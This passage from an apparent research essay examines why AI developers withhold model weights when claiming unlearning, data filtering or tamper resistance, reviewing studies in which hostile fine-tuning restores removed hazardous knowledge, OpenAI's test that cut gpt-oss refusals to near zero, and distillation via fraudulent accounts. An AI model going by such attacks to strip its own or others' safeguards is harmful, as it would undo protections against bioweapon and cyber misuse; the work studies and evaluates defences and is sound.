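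The team also ran a milder but perhaps more revealing test, fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The circuit breakers soon stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more hazardous knowledge than before. A model that recovers its knowledge of virology after training on unrelated text must have had it all along.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in their headline result are "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage many more. They put more hope in the cost of good training material. Based on the cost of the WMDP material, they think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a genuinely dangerous collection. They don't know how far such spending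 would get the attacker.

The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well because they could find the answers in the abstracts, even though they had never learned the material. Circuit breakers prevented this, often leaving a model unable to find an answer that was in the abstract, and the two defences together gave the best protection. But no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

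How much this matters is debatable. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. However, their models were small and could do little more than find an answer in a short passage. A frontier model that can search the literature and reason across fifty papers would offer an attacker much more, even if it had not been trained on any of them.

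It is also unclear how well filtering would work in larger models. The Deep Ignorance models were deliberately modest, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. Rathi and Radford found that filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning up to ten times better than RMU in their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, and that the gap widened as models grew. But their larger filtered models also needed less hostile training, as a share of the original training compute, to catch up with an unfiltered model. Filtering also depends on good labels, which Shilov and colleagues consider hard to obtain for the enormous datasets used to train large models.

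*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the more basic objection that filtering out every harmful document does not limit how fast a model can learn the subject later. Such filtering meets the kind of standard that Deeb and Roger set, because the weights contain no information about those documents. In one experiment, a filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training questions after 293 updates. The researchers then rescaled some of its weights, and it reached 69.3%, about the same as an unfiltered model's 68.9%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without changing the unfiltered model's outputs.

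How quickly a model relearns hazardous knowledge is therefore poor evidence of whether it still held that knowledge. This doesn't overturn the finding that filtered models know little to begin with, but it means that a resistance figure such as 10,000 steps holds for the attacks the developer tried and could be much lower for others.

Filtering may also leave room for improvement. *DETER* (2026) describes models trained on filtered data and steered away from the forbidden subject throughout their original training. At every model size tested, this more than doubled resistance to hostile fine-tuning compared with filtering alone or with RMU.

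### When the attacker keeps going

After a release, an attacker can continue an attack past the point where the developers stopped in their own tests. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six recent defences to four public chat models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful answers for three full passes through the data. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. An automatic judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to the person asking.

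In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. After three passes on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models were almost as harmful as the undefended one, finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

One defence, VAA, withstood attack on one model, keeping Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. But before any attack, the defended model averaged 42.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. In some other runs, the harmful answers came back only as general ability fell, which would leave an attacker with a worse model.

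Zloczower and colleagues also surveyed fifteen defences, including these six, and think they share a weakness. The developers of each defence trained it against only limited tampering, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. With enough further training, the model leaves the region the defence was built to protect.

The study is limited because it used one attack dataset and ran each setting once. These defences also mostly preserve a model's refusals, and a model that refuses still has the knowledge. The results are therefore stronger evidence against robustness claims than against filtering, which the study did not cover. But the results fit a wider pattern. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while other researchers have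 found that the best survive several hundred.

### Does withholding contradict the claim?

A sceptic might say that publishing the treated model should be safe if the treatment removed the dangerous knowledge. On this view, if the developer has to withhold the model because publishing it would be dangerous, the treatment achieved less than the paper implied.

The objection is strong against a developer who claims to have removed a subject and then cites that subject as the reason for withholding the weights. It is stronger against someone who promotes a method as making open release safe but considers a model treated with it too dangerous to release. GRAM comes close to this case, but Roland and colleagues did not cite hazard, so the objection would be unfair to them.

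The objection fails when a model has other dangerous abilities. Suppose a company successfully removes virology from its best model, but the model is still better at breaking into computers than any model the public can download. The company then has a sound reason to withhold the weights, and its decision is no evidence about whether the virology remains. But it should name the other danger, because readers who are told only of a "hazard" may assume the unlearning failed. Developers of very small models can't justify withholding this way, since those models have no other dangerous abilities.

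Even if a developer is right that a model does not know a hazardous subject, the subject can remain a danger because the model may still be able to help someone with it. The filtering experiments suggest that such a model may learn the subject quickly or make good use of papers that someone supplies.

Uncertainty is the most common reason for the objection to fail. Let p be the chance that an attacker could recover the dangerous knowledge, H the harm if that happens, and B the benefit of publishing the weights. On a simple calculation, publishing is worthwhile only if

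B > p × H

If the potential harm is an epidemic, even a 2% chance that the model still holds hazardous knowledge may be far too high to release the weights. Yet a researcher who was 98% sure of a result would normally publish it. A developer can therefore believe the claim, publish it, and reasonably withhold the weights. But it should also express its doubt in the paper, by reporting that its attacks recovered nothing, which is true, rather than that the knowledge is gone, which it evidently isn't sure of.

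The matched baseline contains the dangerous knowledge by design, so withholding it casts no doubt on the unlearning or robustness claim. Its hazard does not justify withholding the treated checkpoint too, because a developer can publish that checkpoint and keep the baseline private, which is roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### How much a release adds

So far I have treated hazard as if the checkpoint were the only one in the world.

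 Attackers can already download many others, and what matters is the difference:

added hazard = hazard of the new checkpoint after the best attack − hazard of the best public model after the best attack

Releasing the RMU version of Zephyr-7B adds almost no hazard, because an attacker who perfectly reversed the unlearning would only recreate the original model, which is already public. Comparing the two checkpoints to find out what RMU hid wouldn't help either, since the attacker can already get that knowledge from the original.

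Some researchers withhold such checkpoints anyway. Zloczower and colleagues released neither their defended models nor the ones they had attacked, and list this among their safeguards against misuse. The defended models are, if anything, harder to misuse than the public models they came from, so hazard is a weak reason to withhold them. It is a little stronger for the attacked models, which are already harmful. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Withholding the checkpoints therefore probably hinders other researchers more than it hinders attackers.

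The hazard argument for withholding weights is strongest when the base model is closed. If Anthropic removed virology knowledge from its best Claude model and published the weights, attackers would have no public original to use instead. They would gain the model's other capabilities even if the removal worked, and the virology knowledge too if it failed. Publishing the matched baseline would give them both. The argument therefore applies to the treated checkpoint as well as the baseline.

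The hazard argument for withholding weights weakens with time. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones, and Kimi K3 later came close to the best American models. As public models improve, releasing an old closed model adds less and less risk, even if unlearning methods don't improve. A developer who withholds a two-year-old checkpoint as hazardous should be able to say what it can do that today's public models can't.

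### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the added hazard before it released gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They reduced the larger gpt-oss model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without damaging its general abilities, and trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

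The biology version beat o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but did worse than o3 on the other in-house tests. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The hacking version barely improved on the original and scored below o3. OpenAI rated o3 below its threshold for high risk, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available to the public.

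OpenAI gave gpt-oss hostile training but compared it with rival open models that had received none, which probably exaggerates the added hazard. Other choices may have understated the danger. OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and it did not try teaching the model the hazardous documents it had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training on them might have raised the scores further.

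They also report that o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, was no better at biology than gpt-oss. The team had expected it to be better because OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, in addition to filtering out hazardous documents, but had not halved them for o4-mini. Halving the data apparently made little difference, unsurprisingly, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. O'Brien's strong filter, by contrast, aimed to remove nearly everything on the subject. The comparison with o4-mini is not evidence about OpenAI's filter for hazardous documents.

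OpenAI withheld the versions of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous, and described how it trained them only in outline. This was sensible even though it found those versions not much more dangerous than existing models, because publishing them would have saved an attacker the expertise, data and money that the study assumed. But withholding them makes OpenAI's worst-case estimate hard to check. Outsiders could refute the estimate by fine-tuning gpt-oss into a more dangerous model than OpenAI did, but failing to do so would not confirm it, because they may lack OpenAI's skill and equipment.

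As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable evaluation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating such tests as necessary.

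Özcan and colleagues also object that the comparison with existing models, which OpenAI applied without outside oversight, relies on a shifting baseline. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best public model, a series of small steps can produce a very dangerous model without any single release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues see the same problem and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk. This is a serious objection to releasing ever stronger new models because each is only slightly riskier than the last. It has little force against releasing an unlearned copy of a model that is already public, because the copy does not raise the baseline for the next developer.

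## Withholding because the base model and its data are proprietary

Even a checkpoint with no dangerous knowledge left in it may be too valuable to give away. A developer who applies a safety treatment to a commercial model usually makes a small change and leaves the rest alone:

θ_treated = θ_base + Δ

θ_base stands for the weights of the commercial model and Δ for the change. The safety claim is about Δ, but to let others test it the developer has to publish θ_treated, which can still write code, summarise contracts and do nearly everything else that customers pay for. Δ can be very small. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers, for instance, are small matrices added to an existing model. With data filtering there is no separate Δ at all, because the developer trains the whole product on the filtered text.

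### What a competitor would gain

A frontier model's weights are the product of computing power, data and a good deal of unpublished engineering. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its report on securing model weights. Someone who gets hold of the weights can skip that expense. They need only enough computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture (the layout of the network), which they might infer from the weights.

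Running a large model is cheap compared with training one. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, priced the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models at the start of 2025, at $200,000 to $300,000, excluding servers. They also note that adapting a model takes little data and computing compared with training it. A rival could therefore adapt a published Claude checkpoint to its own market for a tiny fraction of what Anthropic spent.

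Competitors already go to some trouble to collect a proprietary model's outputs, which give them much less than the weights would. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check how Anthropic traced the accounts, and the company used the episode to argue for export controls on chips. But OpenAI and Google have disclosed similar campaigns, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate.

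A rival with the weights could distil the model on its own machines without risking an account ban. It could also copy the model's probability for every possible next word, rather than only the word the model chose. Competitors can still copy some of the model's abilities through the API, but withholding the weights makes copying slower, less complete and easier to detect.

Releasing a model's weights also reveals proprietary details that companies otherwise keep secret, such as its architecture and size. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, outside reviewers may not disclose these details.

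Companies seem much more willing to disclose a safety technique than the base model and its data. In a later report, RAND observes that a company can keep weights on secured servers, whereas algorithmic insights are harder to protect because they spread through code, documents and conversation. Yet several of the developers who withheld weights published their method in full, so they were evidently not trying to hide it.

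### Guarding the original and publishing the copy

Frontier developers have also promised to protect their weights from theft. RAND describes five levels of security, from level 1, which keeps out amateurs, to level 5, which is for companies that are top targets of the most capable states. Google and Anthropic both use this scale.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's own teams working on AI capabilities. Google reasons that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Anthropic suggests that the whole industry adopt roughly level 4 for models that could stand in for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological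 weapons. For its own models at that threshold, however, it promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

Developers' everyday controls on model weights are fairly strict. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists weights as critical assets, along with training data and customer data. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve access. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to grant employees only temporary access and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers calls for a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

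Publishing the weights of a copy of Claude that had undergone unlearning would make most of the security against theft of the original pointless, because anyone could download a model that differed from Claude only in its knowledge of virology.

But these commitments cover theft, not a company's decision to publish its own weights. Google's framework makes an exception where the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. OpenAI's controls cover weights it has not released, and RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public. A developer could therefore publish a checkpoint without breaking any of these commitments. The commitments do show that the company considers the original model too valuable or too dangerous to lose, so the security reason for withholding depends on whether that judgement is sound.

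Developers who sign the EU code need not apply its protections against theft to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. If a checkpoint would qualify for that exemption, preventing theft is a poor reason to withhold it.

It is also unclear how well companies protect the weights they withhold. A speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* estimated that most frontier developers were between security levels 2 and 3, which would leave them exposed to a determined state. This somewhat weakens the security case for withholding weights, since a hostile government may get them anyway, but it is a poor reason to release them to everyone else.

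### Other people's text

A model's weights can also contain text that belongs to other people. Models learn mostly general patterns, but they memorise part of their training text almost word for word. Anyone with the weights can measure this by giving the model the start of a passage and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each word that follows in the original.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in more than 3,000 experiments. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced nearly the whole text of that novel when given only the first few words.

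A company that trained on copyrighted books or private messages takes a legal risk when it publishes weights. It can filter long verbatim passages from the output of its own service, but not from the output of copies that other people download and run. This is a reasonable ground for withholding weights when the training data is personal. It is a weaker one when the data is copyrighted, because withholding the weights also makes it harder for authors to find out whether a model has memorised their books.

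Contracts may also prevent developers from releasing weights. RAND notes that developers often buy training data from commercial aggregators, and a seller could reasonably forbid the buyer to distribute weights from which others might recover the data. These contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many include such a clause. Anthropic lists contractual obligations to third parties, along with trade secrets and personal privacy, among its reasons for redacting parts of its risk reports. Those rules cover documents rather than weights, but a developer could similarly say that a contract bars release without disclosing its terms.

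EU privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, although Bogen and colleagues stress that how this right applies to trained models is still debated. If it does apply, a developer who released the weights could not carry out later erasure requests on copies that people had already downloaded.

### Why the baseline exposes what the developer removed

Suppose a hospital's records ended up in a training set, a patient asked for theirs to be removed, and the developer announced that the model had unlearned them. To measure the effect of the unlearning, an outsider would want the matched baseline, which still contains the records. Releasing that baseline to support the claim would expose the patient's records to anyone who could extract them.

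Publishing both checkpoints is worse than publishing the baseline alone. For any text x, a reader could calculate

D(x) = log P_base(x) − log P_treated(x)

where P_base and P_treated are the probabilities that the two models give to the text. D will tend to be large for text that the developer tried to remove and close to zero for most other text. Somebody who had no idea what the developer had deleted could search for passages with a high D, using the unlearning as a guide to the secrets.

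Copyright can also be a reason to withhold a baseline. If the baseline can recite a novel, publishing it is almost as bad for the novelist as publishing a pirated copy. This reason doesn't apply if the baseline is already public. A researcher who made Llama 3.1 70B forget Harry Potter would expose nothing new by pointing readers to the original model.

A reference model retrained without the disputed text would not reveal that text, and it would help outsiders interpret the treated model's output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of him might still produce a close likeness by combining other material. Without a reference, an outsider might mistake a similar image from the treated model for failed unlearning. But for a commercial model, making the reference requires a full training run and leaves the developer with another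 copy of a product it can't publish.

Testing unlearning on invented data, such as TOFU's fictional authors, is a simpler way to avoid exposing proprietary data, but researchers usually add the invented data by fine-tuning, which often makes it easier to unlearn. A developer could get better evidence by including invented records in the original training data, although a commercial baseline model would still have been trained on the developer's other data.

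### Who can fairly give this reason

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that developers may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a model, including competitive advantage and privacy, but want them to specify which parts they share. The legitimacy of the reason depends mostly on who owns the base model and whether anyone is selling it.

Claude and Gemini are the clearest cases. Anthropic and Google sell access to these models, so neither could publish a treated checkpoint without giving away its product. Neither company gave this as its reason, but it is a fair inference. The reason should weaken once a company retires a model and stops earning money from it, though the old weights might still reveal techniques used in newer models.

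Academics who apply their methods to a downloadable model have a much weaker case for withholding the result as proprietary. The base model's owner has already released the weights, and the licence usually permits derivatives. Mistral 7B's Apache 2.0 licence, for example, lets people modify the model and distribute the result. Meta attaches more conditions to Llama 3 but also allows modified versions, and several teams that applied unlearning or robustness methods to it have published theirs.

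Meta's licence for the first LLaMA, released in 2023, was stricter. It allowed only research use, and recipients could not pass the model on. Vicuna, a chatbot, was based on LLaMA, so Vicuna's developers published the difference between their weights and Meta's. Anyone who had the original weights could add the difference to them to reconstruct Vicuna. Even a restrictive licence, then, need not prevent researchers from sharing their work with others who have the same base model.

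A licence is much less useful for controlling what happens after a release. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. They conclude that the ability to download the weights matters more than the legal terms.

Gray Swan built Cygnet on a public base model, so, unlike in the usual case, the valuable part was what the company had added. That was a sound commercial reason to withhold the weights, but it meant customers could test the defence Gray Swan was selling only by sending it queries.

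Protecting proprietary information is a weak reason for OpenAI not to release an unfiltered baseline for gpt-oss. OpenAI had already published the filtered models, which revealed their size and architecture. Competitors would learn little more from an unfiltered version, except perhaps something about the filter. If OpenAI had a good reason to withhold that version, it was more likely the hazardous biology that the filter was meant to keep out.

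The argument that the weights are proprietary is even weaker for the small models in the three papers with ties to Anthropic. Nobody would pay for a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, and even the largest of them, GRAM's 5-billion-weight model, is far smaller than many models that people can download for free. Anthropic may have a general rule against releasing weights, which would save it from judging each case. Such a rule would be understandable in a company with so much to lose from a mistake, but it would not make these checkpoints trade secrets.

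### Releasing a part

A developer that can't publish a whole checkpoint might still publish part of it, though how much this helps a verifier depends on which part.

When the base model is public, users can add the difference Δ to its weights to rebuild the modified model, as Vicuna's users did. Δ is nearly useless if the base model is closed, because outsiders can't run the modified model. If Anthropic published Δ for an unlearned version of Claude, they could see how large the change was and which layers it affected. A change confined to a few layers might make them suspect that the unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, but they couldn't prompt the model or try to retrain it.

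An adapter is a compact form of the same thing. The developer leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the original. With a public base model, an adapter is ideal for checking a claim, because the verifier can attach it to get the treated checkpoint and detach it to get the matched baseline. An attacker who has the base model and the adapter can detach it too, so it offers no protection against people who have the weights. If the base model is closed, the adapter helps the verifier no more than Δ did.

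Classifiers are more promising because they can be separate models. Anthropic could publish the original Constitutional Classifiers without publishing Claude. A verifier could then use gradients to search for harmful inputs the classifiers miss, and could count how often they block harmless requests. These tests would show how well the classifiers work, but not how Claude would respond to the inputs they miss. However, if a developer makes a classifier by fine-tuning a commercial model, publishing the classifier exposes that model. The newer detectors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are also of little use without Claude.

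A developer could allow the widest range of tests by applying the same treatment to a smaller model and publishing it with its matched baseline. Outsiders could then retrain the smaller model, inspect its activations and attack it, but they would be testing the method rather than the commercial checkpoint.

Training the sibling from scratch on public text and applying the treatment to it directly avoids two problems with distilling it from the parent. Anthropic notes that frontier companies routinely distil their models into smaller and cheaper versions, but a sibling made this way would carry some of the parent's commercially valuable skill. It might also make the treatment look more effective than it is. If the treated parent retains some virology knowledge but its answers never include it, a sibling trained only on those answers may not pick it up, and would then pass tests that the parent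 would fail. The models in the Anthropic-linked papers were already trained from scratch on public text and treated directly, so publishing them would be an easy place to start.

### The verifier who signs an agreement

Most of the commercial arguments for withholding weights are arguments against giving them to the public, and competitors in particular. A critic can accept these arguments and still ask why the developer won't show the weights to a regulator or auditor who is legally bound to keep them secret. Companies routinely show confidential material to accountants and lawyers without losing their rights in it.

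Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to read its risk reports, with redactions only where needed to comply with the law or preserve the company's legal rights. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including criticism of the company. But the policy does not give them model weights, and Anthropic commits to a full review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and omits information important for judging the risk. OpenAI plans to let government agencies and selected safety organisations examine the capabilities of its Astra model, and said it would recommend security controls to its outside testers for the riskier work.

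A developer might reply that agreements don't stop leaks. RAND knows of one leading model, and arguably a second, whose weights leaked permanently. Both leaks began with copies held outside the developer. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before it appeared online in 2023, and Mistral blamed its January 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. A copy can leak without anyone meaning harm, and a lawsuit afterwards can't undo the leak.

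Protecting a proprietary base model and its data is a good reason not to send a verifier a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason not to let the verifier work on the developer's own servers, where the weights would stay. RAND found that most uses of a model do not require the freedom to read all its weights, and it recommends interfaces that make copying difficult. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that would let its own staff work without direct access to the weights. If Anthropic's researchers can study Claude with such tools, an outside tester could probably use them to run a relearning test.

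Private text needs more care, because a verifier who checks whether a baseline can reproduce a patient's records may end up reading them. The developer could limit this by showing the verifier only probabilities, or by testing only on records whose owners have consented. A data supplier's contract that forbids all outside access could be a harder obstacle, but the developer could ask the supplier for an exception and tell the public if it refused.

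## Compute cost, and whether a small open model can stand in for a frontier one

Most ways of checking a claim cost money, including letting a verifier work on the developer's own servers. Cost is a good explanation for why a developer has no matched baseline, but not for why the treated checkpoint is missing, because the developer has already paid to train that checkpoint by the time the paper appears.

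### What a check costs

Storage is the cheapest part. Each weight usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes and one with 400 billion fills 800. Cloud storage typically costs two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping the larger model would cost $16 a month. Sites such as Hugging Face will also handle the downloads.

Training a matched baseline is much more expensive. The standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

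C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens, close to the scale of the Deep Ignorance models, therefore needs

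C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second for this kind of work. If a training run achieves 40% of that, it needs about 14,600 chip-hours, or nine to ten days on 64 chips. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the run would cost about $40,000 to $51,000.

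The same assumptions, with the lower price, give these rough costs for a single run:

| Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 270 | $740 |
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $5,700 |
| 7 billion | 500 billion | 2.1 × 10²² | 14,600 | $40,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $1.1 million |
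| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million | $68 million |

The last row roughly matches the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and its estimated cost is close to the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4. The best current models probably cost more. Many of them use only some of their weights on each token, so for those models N should count only the weights in use.

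A developer who filters a subject out of the training data has to train a second model on the unfiltered text as a baseline, while one who unlearns the subject from a finished model already has that baseline. The second model would cost another $68 million and the company would never sell it, so the decision not to train it is understandable.

Methods that confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the network could avoid most of this expense. Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking and Roland and colleagues' GRAM both produce a model that the developer can run with or without the part that holds the dangerous knowledge, so a single training run yields both the treated checkpoint and an approximate baseline. The baseline is approximate because a model trained this way, even with every part switched on, still differs a little from one trained normally.

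Training starts from random weights and takes the text in random order, so two models can differ by chance. A reliable comparison of filtered and unfiltered models therefore requires repeated runs. Training three of each would cost about $240,000 at 7 billion weights and over $400 million at 400 billion. Testing a stricter filter requires another run.

Outside testing needs much less computing. The longest fine-tuning attack in Deep Ignorance used 305 million tokens. The same attack on a model with 400 billion weights would take about 500 chip-hours and cost $1,400, or less than $6,000 if it ran at a quarter of the assumed efficiency. Staff time probably costs more, since engineers have to set up secure access, answer the testers' questions and make sure nobody copies the weights. A company that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on the model can afford that, though a small nonprofit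 might struggle to.

A researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) thought companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had the resources to filter their training data. She believed they kept quiet about how they train models because of competition and worries about copyright.

Even retraining the small models in the Anthropic-linked papers would be cheap. On the assumptions above, it would cost an outsider under $1,000 for Rathi and Radford's largest model and about $6,000 for GRAM's, plus the cost of data labelling and failed runs.

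### Publishing the method on a small model

Developers often compromise by demonstrating a method on a small model, publishing that work, and keeping the large model private. This is a sensible way to do research, but whether it supports a claim about the large model depends on how much the method's results change with size.

Failures probably carry over from small models to large ones better than successes do. If a method only hides knowledge in a model with 7 billion weights because its training objective doesn't reward removal, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a model a hundred times larger. But a success on a small model could have several causes that disappear at larger sizes.

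One problem with small models is that they have little capability to lose. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on the WMDP benchmark, so they measured how well the models predicted biology text instead. Rathi and Radford found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical exams after training on ordinary web pages. They switched to a collection of educational pages to get a usable baseline, but their smaller models were still too weak for the exams. Most of the evidence on scaling therefore concerns text prediction, which is only an indirect measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

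The labels were also unusually good for the model's size. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model than any they trained, to help label their data. A company training the best model in the world has no better model to help with labeling. Rathi and Radford raise this problem and ask how much computing it takes to produce reliable labels for a model of a given size.

Larger models may also need less text to learn a subject, or may infer it from harmless material. Casper and colleagues list as open problems whether larger models require more extensive filtering and when a model can learn a dangerous capability from documents that a filter has rightly approved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also treats it as an open question which training content produces which capabilities.

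The best way to filter training data can change with model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text rather than hazards, and finds that the best filter for a language model can be no filter at all, depending on how the model's size and the available data interact. A filter tuned on a small model could easily be the wrong choice for a large one. Hazard filters serve a different purpose and may not behave this way, but testing one small model can't show whether they do. Testing a series of models of increasing size is much better, because it shows how the results change with size.

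### What happens as models grow

Shilov and colleagues built their method for training data with imperfect labels. They confine text labelled as unwanted to the reserved part of the network, and use some of the text labelled as harmless to train the model to work with that part switched off. All other text, including any unwanted text that the labelling missed, updates the whole network.

The hope is that the missed text will mostly change the reserved part anyway, since that is where the network already handles the subject. To measure how far this fails, Shilov and colleagues defined

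leakage = (tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled tokens the masked model saw)

In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of 0.7%. With simple filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

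This is encouraging, but 64 million weights is tiny, and Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. They tested resistance to retraining only on the larger model, which had 254 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia. Recovering its lost biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, or 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 50 steps for a model treated with RMU. Recovery also took 350 steps after a strict filter, which removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, and 325 after a filter that removed only biology. Masking kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6%.

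Rathi and Radford covered a wider range, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. In one, the model could read a medical token but learned nothing from predicting it. In the other, they also replaced the token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. They compared both with removing whole documents, using this measure:

slowdown = (computing used to train the filtered model) / (computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

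At 1.8 billion weights, replacing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, and removing documents caused one of about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is rough. If each model was trained on about twenty tokens per weight, the usual ratio in such studies, the largest used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models in the series. A slowdown in text prediction also doesn't measure safety, although the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

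The advantage over unlearning also depended on the kind of filter. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to retrain the model whose training data had been filtered by replacing tokens as to retrain one treated with RMU. With document filtering, which is closer to what developers have used in practice, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing far more text and training a larger model, with some loss of general performance. Shilov and colleagues raise a related concern, citing data-poisoning research in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous text works the same way, a larger model needs a more accurate filter to stay as safe as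 a smaller one.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. They want scaling studies to include models with more than 7 billion parameters.

Roland and colleagues went up to 5 billion, with seven sizes of model starting at 50 million. They scored models by how far through its training an ordinary model of the same size reached equal performance:

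compute ratio = (training steps the ordinary model needs to match the treated model) / (training steps in the ordinary model's full run)

A ratio of 1 means the treated model predicts text on a subject as well as the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

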